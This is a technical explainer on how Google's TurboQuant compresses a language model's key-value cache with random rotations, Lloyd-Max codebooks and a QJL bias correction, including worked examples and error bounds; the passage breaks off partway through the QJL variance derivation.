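# How Google's TurboQuant uses vector quantization to compress the key-value cache

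## The key-value cache and what it means to quantize it

TurboQuant is a method for compressing vectors, meaning lists of numbers, so that each number takes only a few bits. Researchers at Google Research, Google DeepMind and New York University published it in April 2025. It is best known for compressing the key-value cache (KV cache), the intermediate results that a large language model keeps in memory while it reads a prompt and writes an answer. In a long conversation the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, and the processor has to reread all of it for every piece of text the model adds. TurboQuant stores each number in the cache in about 2.5 to 4 bits, instead of the usual 16.

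### What the cache holds

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are roughly equivalent to words (Lockwood, 2026, *What are KV caches really?*). It handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, which causes the pause before a chatbot starts to answer. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next.

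Inside the model, every token passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention mixes in information from the tokens before it. To do this the layer multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The inner product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, then add up) is the attention score of that earlier token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, a paper on an earlier method for compressing the cache, write the step as

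$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(t_Q X_K^\top), \qquad t_O = A X_V,$$

where $t_Q$ is the current query, the rows of $X_K$ and $X_V$ are the keys and values of all tokens so far, and $t_O$ is the output. (Most models also divide the scores by a constant first, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

Softmax is exponential, so modest errors in a score can matter. If two earlier tokens have scores of 4 and 1, their weights are about 95% and 5%. If compression lowers the first score to 3, the weights become about 88% and 12%, and the second token's weight is about two and a half times what it should be.

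In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its key and value never change once the model has computed them. Later tokens need both, so the model stores them in the key-value cache. It discards the token's query, which is used only once. At each step, the model computes one new key and one new value for every attention head (a layer runs several heads in parallel, each on its own shorter vectors), adds them to the cache, and reads back all the old ones. Without the cache, it would have to recompute the keys and values of the entire text at every step.

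### How large the cache gets

The arithmetic is easy to do for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that appears in much of the research on cache compression. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 32 layers and a width of 4,096, divided among 32 attention heads, so each head works with vectors of 128 coordinates. But there are only 8 key-value heads. Four query heads share each of them, an arrangement called grouped-query attention, which Meta chose partly to shrink the cache. In BF16, the standard 16-bit format, a number takes 2 bytes, and one token adds

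$$2 \text{ (key and value)} \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}.$$

The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens. At that length, the cache takes up 16 GiB, or 17.2 GB in decimal units. The model's 8 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, take up about 16 GB, so a single user with a full-length document needs about as much memory for the cache as for the model. If each of the 32 heads kept its own keys and values, the cache would be four times as large.

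Cache size varies considerably between models. Denneman (2026), in *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, applies the same formula to Llama-3.1-70B and gets 327,680 bytes per token, or 42.95 GB at full length. The 70B model has almost nine times the weights of the 8B model but only two and a half times the cache, because it has more layers but the same 8 key-value heads. The spread is much wider among the models of 2026. Raschka's gallery of model architectures lists 144 KiB per token for Qwen3 8B and about 9.6 KiB for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which stores one shared entry for every 4 tokens in some layers and for every 128 in others. Cutting the cache to a quarter of its size would save 12 GiB on a full-length Llama-3.1-8B context, but about 0.9 GiB on DeepSeek V4-Pro at the same length.

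### Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

A large cache runs into two limits. The first is memory capacity. Nvidia's H100, a processor (GPU) commonly used for this work, has 80 GB of memory, and the newer H200 has 141 GB, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026). Llama-3.1-8B leaves about 64 GB free on an H100, which is enough for three full-length caches, or would be enough for fourteen if each were a quarter of the size. The number that fit matters commercially because operators cut the cost of each request by processing many together. Liu and colleagues cite PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for which 512 simultaneous requests of 2,048 tokens together need 3 TB of cache, three times the size of the model.

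These figures are minimums. Raschka warns that padding and working buffers usually push real memory use higher, and sometimes the gap is large. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Llama 3.1 8b Instruct*, a user expected the weights and cache to take about 32 GB together, but ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU at around 60,000 tokens, less than half the intended length.

The other limit is bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can move data from its main memory to the small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units. The GPU must load the whole cache for every token it generates, but it does very little arithmetic on each number. Liu and colleagues point out that the computing cores are essentially idle while the cache loads. Engineers call such work memory-bound, meaning that moving fewer bytes would speed it up but faster arithmetic would not.

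Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, measured the effect for Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, serving one request at a time with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The time per generated token fitted a straight line:

$$\text{time per token} \approx 6.44 \text{ ms} + 0.0000437 \text{ ms} \times \text{tokens in the input}.$$

At 131,072 tokens, slightly past the end of their measurements, the second term comes to 5.7 ms, so a full cache nearly doubles the time per token. The slope can also serve as a check on the explanation. Reading 128 KiB in 0.0000437 ms means 3.0 TB per second, not far below the 3.35 TB per second for which Nvidia rates the chip. Nearly all of the added time, then, seems to be reading time. (Reading 16 GB of weights at the same speed takes a little over 5 ms, which accounts for most of the fixed part.)

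Kübler and colleagues then switched both the cache and the attention computation to FP8, a format with 8 bits per number. The slope fell to 54% of its former value, close to the ideal of half, while the fixed part rose by only 0.14 ms. This result is a reason to go lower still, to 4 or 3 bits. However, the GPU has to convert the compressed numbers back into ordinary ones before it can compute with them, and if that takes long enough, it cancels the gain.

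The cache matters more when a server handles many requests at once. A server that handles eight requests together reads the weights once for all eight, but it has to read eight caches. Long documents and AI agents with long histories make each cache larger, and *SealKV* (Balın, December 2026), a paper on cache compression, calls the cache "the dominant cost of LLM serving" for such work.

### Rounding a block of numbers

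Ordinary lossless compression, the kind used in zip files, does not help much. *Speculative KV coding* (Finn, 2026) found that a BF16 cache contains about 11 bits of information per 16-bit number, so a perfect lossless coder would save around 30%. Finn achieves up to about fourfold compression by using a second model that takes less compute to run to predict the contents of the cache. Most methods instead accept some error and quantize the cache. They replace each number with the nearest entry in a short list, called the codebook, and store only that entry's position. With four entries, a position takes 2 bits.

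The common way to choose the entries is to take a block of numbers, note its minimum and maximum, and space the allowed values evenly between them. For a block $X$ and $B$ bits per number, Liu and colleagues give the recipe as

$$z = \min X, \quad s = \frac{\max X - \min X}{2^B - 1}, \quad Q(X) = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{X - z}{s}\right), \quad X' = Q(X)\cdot s + z.$$

The offset $z$ is called the zero-point, $s$ is the scale, and $X'$ is the reconstruction. For example, a block might contain the four numbers 0.9, −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, stored at 2 bits each. The offset is −0.6 and the scale is 1.5/3 = 0.5, so the four allowed values are −0.6, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.9.

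| Original | Stored index | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The residual is the original minus the reconstruction. Its squared length, 0² + 0² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, is one measure of the error. If the original vector is a key, however, the model uses it to compute an attention score. With the query (1, 0, 2, 1), the true score is 1.6 and the score from the reconstruction is 1.1. With the query (1, 1, −1, 2), both scores are 1.2, so the same rounding causes no error. The error in a score is the inner product of the query with the residual, so it depends on the residual's direction as well as its length.

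### The two error measures

Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, define both measures for a general quantizer. A quantizer $Q$ turns a vector $x$ of $d$ coordinates into a string of $b \cdot d$ bits, and $b$ is its bit-width, the average number of bits per coordinate. A second map, dequantization, turns the bits back into an approximate vector $\tilde{x}$. The mean-squared error (MSE) is

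$$D_{\text{mse}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert^2\right],$$

and the inner-product error, for any other vector $y$ such as a query, is

$$D_{\text{prod}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lvert \langle y, x\rangle - \langle y, \tilde{x}\rangle \rvert^2\,\right].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the quantizer's random choices, not over data. Zandieh and colleagues assume nothing about $x$ and $y$ and want the errors to stay small even for the worst possible pair, which is why the method needs no sample data in advance.

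TurboQuant also requires its inner-product quantizer to be unbiased, meaning $\mathbb{E}[\langle y, \tilde{x}\rangle] = \langle y, x\rangle$. An unbiased quantizer can still get any single score wrong, but its errors average to zero over its random choices. A quantizer with low MSE can still be biased if, for example, it shrinks every score by a tenth, and averaging would not remove that error.

The appropriate measure of quantization error differs slightly between the cache's keys and values. Keys enter the computation only through inner products with queries, so the error in those inner products is the more direct measure. The model computes a weighted sum of the values, so the relevant error for a value is the distance between it and its reconstruction.

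### The cost of the constants

The example has so far counted only the indices, but the computer also needs the offset and the scale to reconstruct the block. At 16 bits each, they add 32 bits to a block whose indices take only 8 bits in total. Blocks are usually much larger than four numbers, which spreads this overhead. For a block of $g$ numbers, it is $32/g$ bits per number. *PolarQuant* (2025), a different work from the Google method of the same name, gives the two usual cases as 1 bit per number for blocks of 32 and 0.25 bits for blocks of 128.

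One extra bit per number adds 50% to the size of a 2-bit cache. Liu and colleagues used blocks of 32 in all their KIVI experiments, so their 2-bit cache actually takes 3 bits per number. Zandieh and colleagues also count the extra bit, and list KIVI at 3 and 5 bits in their comparison.

In a large block, one extreme value makes the rounding less accurate for many other numbers. If the 0.5 in the example were 9.0, the scale would rise from 0.5 to 3.2. The allowed values would then be −0.6, 2.6, 5.8 and 9.0, and the other three numbers would all round to −0.6. Smaller blocks limit this error to fewer numbers, but they need more constants.

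Google says TurboQuant removes this overhead. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) write in *TurboQuant*, the post that brought the method to wide attention, that the constants "can add 1 or 2 extra bits per number", which partly defeats the purpose of compressing. The figure goes back to *QJL* (2024), an earlier cache-compression paper by Zandieh and others. It is correct for small blocks. The overhead reaches 2 bits with blocks of 16 and 16-bit constants, or blocks of 32 and 32-bit constants. For blocks of 128, the figure overstates the overhead by a factor of four or more, so how much TurboQuant gains by removing it depends a good deal on the block size of the method it is compared with.

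TurboQuant first applies a random rotation, which makes the coordinates of any vector follow nearly the same known distribution. One fixed codebook therefore works for all of them, and TurboQuant does not need an offset and a scale for each block. It still stores each vector's length, so a small overhead remains.

### Scalar and vector quantization

The block recipe is an example of scalar quantization, which rounds each coordinate separately. A vector quantizer in the narrower sense picks one index for several coordinates together. One example is product quantization, a standard technique in search engines and one of the methods Zandieh and colleagues compare with theirs. In their 2-bit setup, product quantization cuts a vector into groups of four coordinates and replaces each group with an index into a codebook of 256 entries, each a list of four numbers. The index takes 8 bits, which is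 2 bits per coordinate.

A scalar quantizer with four allowed values per coordinate also offers 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations for a group of four coordinates, using the same 8 bits, but those combinations have to form a grid. The 256 entries of a vector codebook can lie anywhere, so they can be concentrated where the data are, which can lower the error at the same bit-width. However, the codebook must be fitted to sample data beforehand, usually with a clustering algorithm called k-means, and its size grows exponentially with the size of the group. One joint codebook for a 128-coordinate key at 2 bits per coordinate would need 2²⁵⁶ entries. Fitting codebooks as the cache fills is also unattractive, because a user is waiting while new vectors arrive.

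The full title of the TurboQuant paper contains the phrase "online vector quantization". "Online" means that the method handles each vector as it arrives. "Vector quantization" here broadly means any map from a vector to a string of bits, which may mislead readers who have the narrower sense in mind. After the rotation, the method looks up each coordinate separately, as a scalar quantizer does. One version adds a second stage that uses 1 bit per coordinate to remove the bias from inner products.

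### From preprint to conference

Amir Zandieh and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research, Majid Daliri of New York University and Majid Hadian of Google DeepMind posted the paper as a preprint in April 2025. They reported "absolute quality neutrality" for the KV cache at 3.5 bits per number and "marginal quality degradation" at 2.5 bits.

Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues next submitted TurboQuant to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. ICLR set a paper deadline of 24 September 2025 and scheduled its decisions for January 2026. TechInformed found on OpenReview, the conference's review website, that ICLR had accepted the paper as a poster. The conference abstract repeats the two claims from April 2025.

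Google Research published its post, by Zandieh and Mirrokni, on 24 March 2026, eleven months after the preprint. They go further than the abstract, writing that TurboQuant compresses the cache to 3 bits without any loss of accuracy and shrinks the memory for keys and values at least sixfold. They present it alongside two earlier methods that they say it relies on, QJL and Google's own PolarQuant. The conference took place in Rio de Janeiro the following month, on dates the ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists as 23 to 27 April 2026.

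## Random rotation and one fixed codebook

The MSE version of TurboQuant (TurboQuant_mse in the paper) is designed to minimize mean-squared error. It uses only the random rotation and the fixed codebook, without the second stage that removes bias.

### The steps

Before any data arrive, Zandieh and colleagues prepare a $d \times d$ rotation matrix $\Pi$ and a codebook of $2^b$ centroids, $c_1, \dots, c_{2^b}$. To generate $\Pi$, they fill a matrix with independent normal random numbers and apply a QR decomposition, which makes the columns perpendicular to one another and gives each a length of 1. They use the same matrix and codebook for every vector.

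Storing a vector $x$ takes three steps:

1. Compute the length $\lVert x \rVert$, store it as an ordinary floating-point number, and divide $x$ by it, so that the result has length 1.
2. Multiply by the rotation matrix, which gives $y = \Pi x / \lVert x \rVert$.
3. For each coordinate $y_j$, find the nearest centroid and store its index, which takes $b$ bits.

To reconstruct the vector, the method looks up the centroid for each index, which gives $\tilde{y}$, and then reverses the rotation and the scaling:

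$$\tilde{x} = \lVert x \rVert \, \Pi^\top \tilde{y}.$$

Because $\Pi$ is a rotation matrix, its transpose $\Pi^\top$ undoes it. Software can regenerate $\Pi$ from a random seed instead of storing it with the data. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026), which presents the MSE version as a special case of an earlier method called EDEN, uses a seed this way in its pseudocode.

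### What the rotation does

A random rotation $\Pi$ sends any fixed vector $x$ of length 1 to a uniformly random point on the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. This is because following $\Pi$ with any fixed rotation $U$ gives a random rotation with the same distribution as $\Pi$. So $U\Pi x$ has the same distribution as $\Pi x$, which means no part of the sphere is more likely than any other part of the same size. The distribution of $\Pi x$ is therefore the same for every starting vector $x$.

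The distribution of a single coordinate then follows from geometry. D'Alberto (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*, derives it by fixing one coordinate at the value $t$. The squares of the others must add up to $1 - t^2$, so the others lie on a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$. The surface of that sphere shrinks quickly as $t$ moves away from zero, especially when there are many dimensions. With a correction for the slope of the larger sphere at $t$, the density is

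$$f(t) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 \le t \le 1.$$

The factor in front, which contains the gamma function $\Gamma$, only makes the total probability equal 1. This is a Beta distribution, stretched to run from −1 to 1. For $d = 2$ it is U-shaped, for $d = 3$ it is flat, and by $d = 8$ it is a mild bell. For large $d$ the power of $1-t^2$ is very close to $e^{-dt^2/2}$, the shape of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. (The variance needs no calculus. The $d$ squares add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be $1/d$.)

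A key in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 coordinates, so after the key is scaled to length 1 and rotated, each coordinate has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.088. Fewer than 1 coordinate in 10,000 is larger than 0.35 in size. This holds even for the vector $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which has all its length in one coordinate and is about the worst case for block-by-block rounding. The rotation turns it into the first column of $\Pi$, whose 128 entries are moderate in size. At this dimension the normal distribution is a good substitute for the Beta distribution, and the best 1-bit centroids for the two differ by about 0.2%.

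Every coordinate has the same distribution, so one codebook suits them all. Rounding the coordinates one at a time can still waste bits if they are related, as in a photograph, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. After a random rotation in high dimensions, distinct coordinates are almost independent, so there is very little of this kind of pattern to exploit. They are not quite independent because their squares must add up to 1, but the effect is small. If one of the 128 coordinates is 0.3, which is more than three standard deviations from zero, the typical size of the others falls only from 0.088 to 0.085.

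### Finding the centroids

The codebook should minimize the average squared distance from a coordinate to its nearest centroid. Zandieh and colleagues treat this as one-dimensional k-means clustering, with the known density in place of a set of data points. They solve it with the Lloyd-Max procedure, which uses two properties of the best codebook. The boundary between two neighbouring centroids is halfway between them, since each coordinate goes to the nearer one. Each centroid is the average of the values that round to it, since the average has the smallest mean squared distance to them. The procedure starts from a guess and enforces the two properties in turn until nothing changes.

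The 1-bit codebook requires no iteration. By symmetry, the boundary is 0 and the centroids are plus and minus the average absolute value of a coordinate, or $\pm\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 128$, they are about ±0.071.

With 2 bits there are two positive centroids and their mirror images. The calculation is simplest with a normal distribution, in units of one standard deviation. Suppose the first guess for the boundary between the two positive centroids is 1. The average of a normal variable between 0 and 1 is 0.460, and above 1 it is 1.525. The new boundary is halfway between these averages, at 0.992. The averages are now 0.457 and 1.519, and the boundary moves to 0.988. The changes get smaller each time, and the centroids settle at 0.453 and 1.510, with the boundary at 0.982. A bell-shaped density of this kind has only one solution, but for some other distributions the procedure can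 settle on a codebook that is not the best one.

Multiplying by 0.088 gives the 2-bit codebook for $d = 128$. The centroids are about ±0.040 and ±0.133, with boundaries at 0 and ±0.087. Unlike the evenly spaced levels of the block recipe, the two middle centroids are 0.080 apart and the outer ones are 0.093 from their neighbours, because more coordinates fall near zero. The codebook depends only on $d$ and $b$, so Zandieh and colleagues compute one for each useful bit-width and store it. Any model whose keys and values have 128 coordinates can use the same four numbers.

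### A 2-bit example

Suppose four of a key's 128 rotated coordinates are 0.031, −0.112, 0.095 and −0.004. With the centroids numbered from 0 to 3 in ascending order, the method stores these coordinates as follows.

| Rotated coordinate | Stored index | Centroid | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 2 | 0.040 | −0.009 |
| −0.112 | 0 | −0.133 | 0.021 |
| 0.095 | 3 | 0.133 | −0.038 |
| −0.004 | 1 | −0.040 | 0.036 |

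The four indices fit into one byte. The value 0.095 has the largest residual because it lies just beyond the boundary at 0.087. The value −0.004 has the next largest because the codebook has no entry near zero.

The squared residuals average about 0.00082. If all 128 coordinates had that average squared error, the total would be 0.104, or about a tenth of the vector's squared length of 1. The inverse rotation then mixes these errors, so each of the 128 original channels receives a little of each error.

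### Theorem 1

Zandieh and colleagues state the accuracy of the MSE version in their Theorem 1. For any vector of length 1 and any bit-width $b$,

$$D_{\text{mse}} \le \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b} \approx \frac{2.72}{4^b},$$

and for 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits the error is approximately 0.36, 0.117, 0.03 and 0.009. Ann, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization*, recomputed these four values with more digits. At 3 bits the more precise figure is 0.0345, so the published 0.03 is about 13% too low.

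| Bits per coordinate | Theorem 1 | Ann and colleagues | General bound | Typical error as a share of the vector's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.363 | 0.680 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.0345 | 0.043 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0095 | 0.011 | 10% |

The last column is the square root of the recomputed error, which gives the typical distance between a key and its reconstruction as a fraction of the key's length. At 2 bits, this is a third. For a vector whose length is not 1, the squared error grows with the square of the length.

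The proof is short. A rotation does not change distances, so the distance between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ equals the distance between $y$ and $\tilde{y}$. The square of that distance is a sum over the $d$ coordinates, each of which has the same distribution and uses the same codebook. The expected total is therefore $d$ times the expected squared error of one coordinate:

$$D_{\text{mse}} = d \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[(y_1 - \tilde{y}_1)^2\big].$$

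This step does not need the coordinates to be independent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The problem is now to quantize a single coordinate with a known density. Solving it numerically gives an expected squared error per coordinate of about $0.36/d$ for 1 bit and $0.117/d$ for 2 bits. Summing over all $d$ coordinates cancels the $1/d$, so the theorem's values do not depend on the dimension.

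For larger bit-widths the proof uses the Panter-Dite formula, a classical result on scalar quantizers with many levels. When the interval that rounds to one centroid is narrow, the density inside it is almost flat, and an interval of width $w$ has a mean squared error of $w^2/12$. The best codebook makes the intervals narrower where the density is higher, and adding up their errors gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1 - \tilde{y}_1)^2\big] \approx \frac{1}{12}\left(\int f(t)^{1/3}\,dt\right)^3 \frac{1}{4^b} = \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{2d}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b}.$$

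One more bit doubles the number of intervals and halves their widths, so it cuts the error to a quarter. The formula is an approximation that becomes exact as the number of bits grows, but Theorem 1 uses it as an upper limit for every $b$. The recomputed values for 1 to 4 bits all lie below that limit. At these low bit counts, an extra bit divides the error by 3.1 to 3.6 instead of 4.

The theorem covers any vector, but its result is an average over random rotations, whereas a real system draws one rotation and uses it for the whole cache. D'Alberto points out that a single rotation cannot make uneven data even. If many keys point in nearly the same direction, they still will after the rotation. In D'Alberto's tests with 8-coordinate vectors that all lay along one line, the histogram of rotated coordinates was nearly flat rather than bell-shaped as the Beta distribution predicts. The theorem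 still gives the expected error of each key, but nearly identical keys get nearly identical residuals, so their errors do not average out across tokens as independent errors would.

### In what sense this is vector quantization

Every stored index depends on the whole vector, since each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of all 128 original ones. The possible reconstructions of a key of length 1 form a joint codebook, with $2^{256}$ entries at 2 bits per coordinate. No computer could store this codebook as a table, but TurboQuant can compute any entry from four centroids and a rotation matrix.

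However, the entries still form a grid. Each grid point represents a box-shaped region, and rounder regions of the same volume would have a smaller average error. The near-independence of the coordinates does not remove this disadvantage, because a joint codebook has a smaller average error than a grid even when the coordinates are completely independent.

Ann and colleagues measured how much error comes from rounding each coordinate separately. Their method, BlockQuant, also rotates first, but then rounds two or three coordinates together. Its codebooks are derived from the known distribution on the sphere, so it needs no sample data either. At 2 bits, the error falls from 0.117 to 0.108 for pairs and 0.101 for groups of three. At 4 bits, it falls from 0.0095 to 0.0078 and 0.0071, a reduction of about a quarter in the last case. Larger groups reduce the error further. *Transforms for LLM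 Quantization* (2026), a paper on compressing model weights, gives 2-bit errors for normally distributed numbers of 0.118 with a scalar codebook, 0.089 with an eight-dimensional one and 0.069 at dimension 256, against a theoretical minimum of 0.063. However, grouping coordinates makes the nearest entry harder to find. At 2 bits, TurboQuant compares each coordinate with four centroids, whereas a plain search over a codebook for groups of three has to consider 64 entries.

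### A cheaper substitute for the rotation

The rotation takes the most computation of any step in the method. Each of the 128 outputs is a weighted sum of 128 inputs, so rotating one vector takes $128^2 = 16{,}384$ multiplications. Attention can avoid most of the inverse rotations. Because rotations preserve inner products, the GPU can score a stored key by rotating the query once and taking its inner product with $\tilde{y}$. It can also add up the weighted values in rotated form and rotate the sum back once. But it still has to apply the forward rotation to every new key and value.

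Many implementations therefore use a randomized Hadamard transform. It flips the sign of each coordinate at random. Then it replaces pairs of numbers $(a, b)$ by their sum and difference, $(a+b,\ a-b)$, and repeats this with different pairings. After seven rounds, each of the 128 outputs is a sum of all 128 inputs with various signs. Each round takes 128 additions or subtractions, so the total is 896. The only random data to store are the 128 signs. In general, the transform takes $d \log_2 d$ operations instead of $d^2$. Dividing the results by $\sqrt{d}$ restores the original length, and *Fast-TurboQuant* (2026) builds that division into the codebook, so no multiplications remain.

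The transform preserves lengths and inner products, just as a full rotation does. However, it does not send every vector to a uniformly random point on the sphere. For $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ there are only two possible results, one the negative of the other, as Zilca and Mendelson (2026) note in *Approximating Uniform Random Rotations by Two-Stage Structured Hadamard Rotations in High Dimensions*. All 128 coordinates of the result have the same size, $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.088$. This happens to lie just beyond the boundary at 0.087, so the 2-bit codebook rounds every one of them to ±0.133. The total error is about 0.26, more than twice what Theorem 1 promises. (At 1 bit the same vector is lucky, with an error of about 0.04 instead of 0.36.)

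Applying the transform twice, with fresh random signs, largely removes the problem. *Quantizing With Randomized Hadamard Transforms* (Ben-Basat, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every possible input, the cumulative probabilities of a rescaled coordinate after two transforms differ from those of a standard normal variable by at most $1.28/\sqrt{d}$. The first transform spreads the vector's length over many coordinates. Each output of the second is then a sum of many small terms with random signs, which is close to normal by the central limit theorem.

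At $d = 128$ the proven limit is 0.11, but the actual gap can be much smaller. For $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, Ben-Basat and colleagues calculated a gap of 0.34 after one transform and 0.035 after two, and they estimated 0.012 after three. They also worked out the consequences for two earlier quantizers that round each coordinate separately, and they expect similar guarantees for others of this type, which would include the MSE version of TurboQuant.

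Zilca and Mendelson independently proved a slightly weaker limit for single coordinates. They also showed that after two transforms, the distribution of the whole vector remains measurably different from the uniform distribution, however large $d$ becomes. This difference doesn't harm the MSE version, because its expected error depends only on the distributions of individual coordinates.

It can matter for joint codebooks such as BlockQuant's. Two coordinates can each look normally distributed and still depend strongly on each other, and Ben-Basat and colleagues found that this can happen after two transforms when the input has only a few nonzero entries. They proved that a third transform is enough for codebooks over small blocks. In a test on vectors with $d = 128$ and 32 nonzero entries, using a published codebook for pairs of coordinates, three transforms gave 8.6% less error than one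 and 1.8% less than two, and did as well as a full random rotation.

Real cache vectors are probably easier than these constructed cases. Ben-Basat and colleagues also give a quick test, requiring one pass over a vector, to check whether its length is already spread out enough for one transform to suffice. They applied it to vectors from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. All 96 key-value cache vectors passed, but about half of the 336 activation vectors, which hold other intermediate results of the model, did not. This is a small sample from one model, and the vectors had 512 coordinates, four times as many as a Llama-3.1-8B key.

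*DASHQuant* (Feng, Indyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a single transform and shifts the codebook's boundaries by a random amount, a technique called dithering. The paper proves that the error approaches the same $2.72/4^b$ for every input as the number of bits $b$ grows. At the low bit-widths that matter for the cache, the shift reduces accuracy. In the paper's tests on 100,000 vectors at a time, TurboQuant with a full rotation had lower error at low bit-widths, and the two methods matched at 6 bits.

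Feng and colleagues also timed both methods at 3 bits on an Nvidia H200. DASHQuant was faster on vectors with 1,536 and 3,072 coordinates. It was slower on vectors with 200 coordinates, which it had to pad to 256 because the transform only works on lengths that are powers of two. Keys and values are even shorter, so an eighteenfold reduction in arithmetic may not save time on them.

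## Bias in attention scores and the one-bit correction

The MSE version reconstructs vectors that are too short on average, so attention scores are too small. Zandieh and colleagues correct this bias in the inner-product version (TurboQuant_prod), which uses one bit per coordinate for the correction. It is doubtful that attention benefits from using the bit this way, and the best-known open implementations omit the correction.

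### Why scores shrink

The shrinkage follows from the Lloyd-Max rule that each centroid is the average of the coordinates that round to it. Among the coordinates $y_j$ that round to a centroid $c$, the product of the original value and the reconstructed one averages $c \cdot c$, which is also the square of the reconstructed value. Adding up over all coordinates gives $\mathbb{E}\langle y, \tilde{y}\rangle = \mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde{y}\rVert^2$. For a key of length 1, the mean-squared error then simplifies:

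$$D_{\text{mse}} = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\langle y, \tilde{y}\rangle + \mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde{y}\rVert^2 = 1 - \mathbb{E}\langle y, \tilde{y}\rangle.$$

Reversing the rotation does not change inner products, so the reconstruction $\tilde{x}$ has an average inner product of $1 - D_{\text{mse}}$ with the key $x$, instead of the correct value of 1.

A query usually points in some other direction than the key. However, the random rotation is as likely to push the reconstruction to one side of the key as to the other, so the sideways errors cancel on average. The average reconstruction is just a shorter copy of the key, and for any query $q$

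$$\mathbb{E}\langle q, \tilde{x}\rangle = (1 - D_{\text{mse}})\,\langle q, x\rangle.$$

At 1 bit, the factor is exactly $2/\pi$ in high dimensions. Zandieh and colleagues derive this case but show only by experiment that the bias fades as the bit-width grows. The factors for the other bit-widths come from applying the formula to the errors in the previous section. The last two columns are for two tokens whose true scores are 4 and 2.

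| Bits | Average score as a share of the true one | Scores of 4 and 2 become | Ratio of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 4.00 and 2.00 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.55 and 1.27 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3.53 and 1.77 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 3.86 and 1.93 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 3.96 and 1.98 | 7.2 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and multiplying every score by 0.64 shrinks those differences. The tokens keep the same ranking, but attention spreads more evenly over them, as it does when a user raises a model's temperature setting. The effect is largest for tokens that stand out. At 2 bits, a token that scores 8 when all the others score 0 drops to about 7.1, which cuts its weight relative to the others by a factor of 2.6. At 4 bits, the same token loses about 7% of its relative weight.

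### QJL

To remove the bias, Zandieh and colleagues use QJL, short for Quantized Johnson-Lindenstrauss. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is a classical result that random projections roughly preserve distances between vectors. QJL multiplies a vector by a $d \times d$ matrix $S$ of independent standard normal numbers and keeps only the sign of each result. A second formula turns the signs $z$ back into a vector:

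$$Q_{\text{qjl}}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(Sx), \qquad Q_{\text{qjl}}^{-1}(z) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi/2}}{d}\, S^\top z.$$

It may seem odd that signs alone can give a correct inner product. The reason is clearest for a single row $s$ of the matrix. For a key of length 1, the method stores only whether $s \cdot x$ is positive or negative. When a query arrives, the method computes $s \cdot q$ at full precision and multiplies it by the stored sign. Now split the query into a part along the key and a perpendicular part, $q = \langle q, x\rangle x + q_\perp$. On average the product is

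$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s\cdot q)\,\mathrm{sign}(s\cdot x)\big] = \langle q, x\rangle\,\mathbb{E}\lvert s\cdot x\rvert + \mathbb{E}\big[(s\cdot q_\perp)\,\mathrm{sign}(s\cdot x)\big] = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\langle q, x\rangle.$$

The second term vanishes because $s\cdot q_\perp$ and $s\cdot x$ are independent normal variables with mean zero. The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The constant $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ in the formula for $Q_{\text{qjl}}^{-1}$ cancels it, so each row gives an unbiased estimate of the inner product, and QJL averages $d$ of these estimates.

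A single row's estimate is very noisy. The square of a sign is always 1, so its variance is at most $\frac{\pi}{2}\lVert q\rVert^2$. Averaging over $d$ independent rows gives the bound

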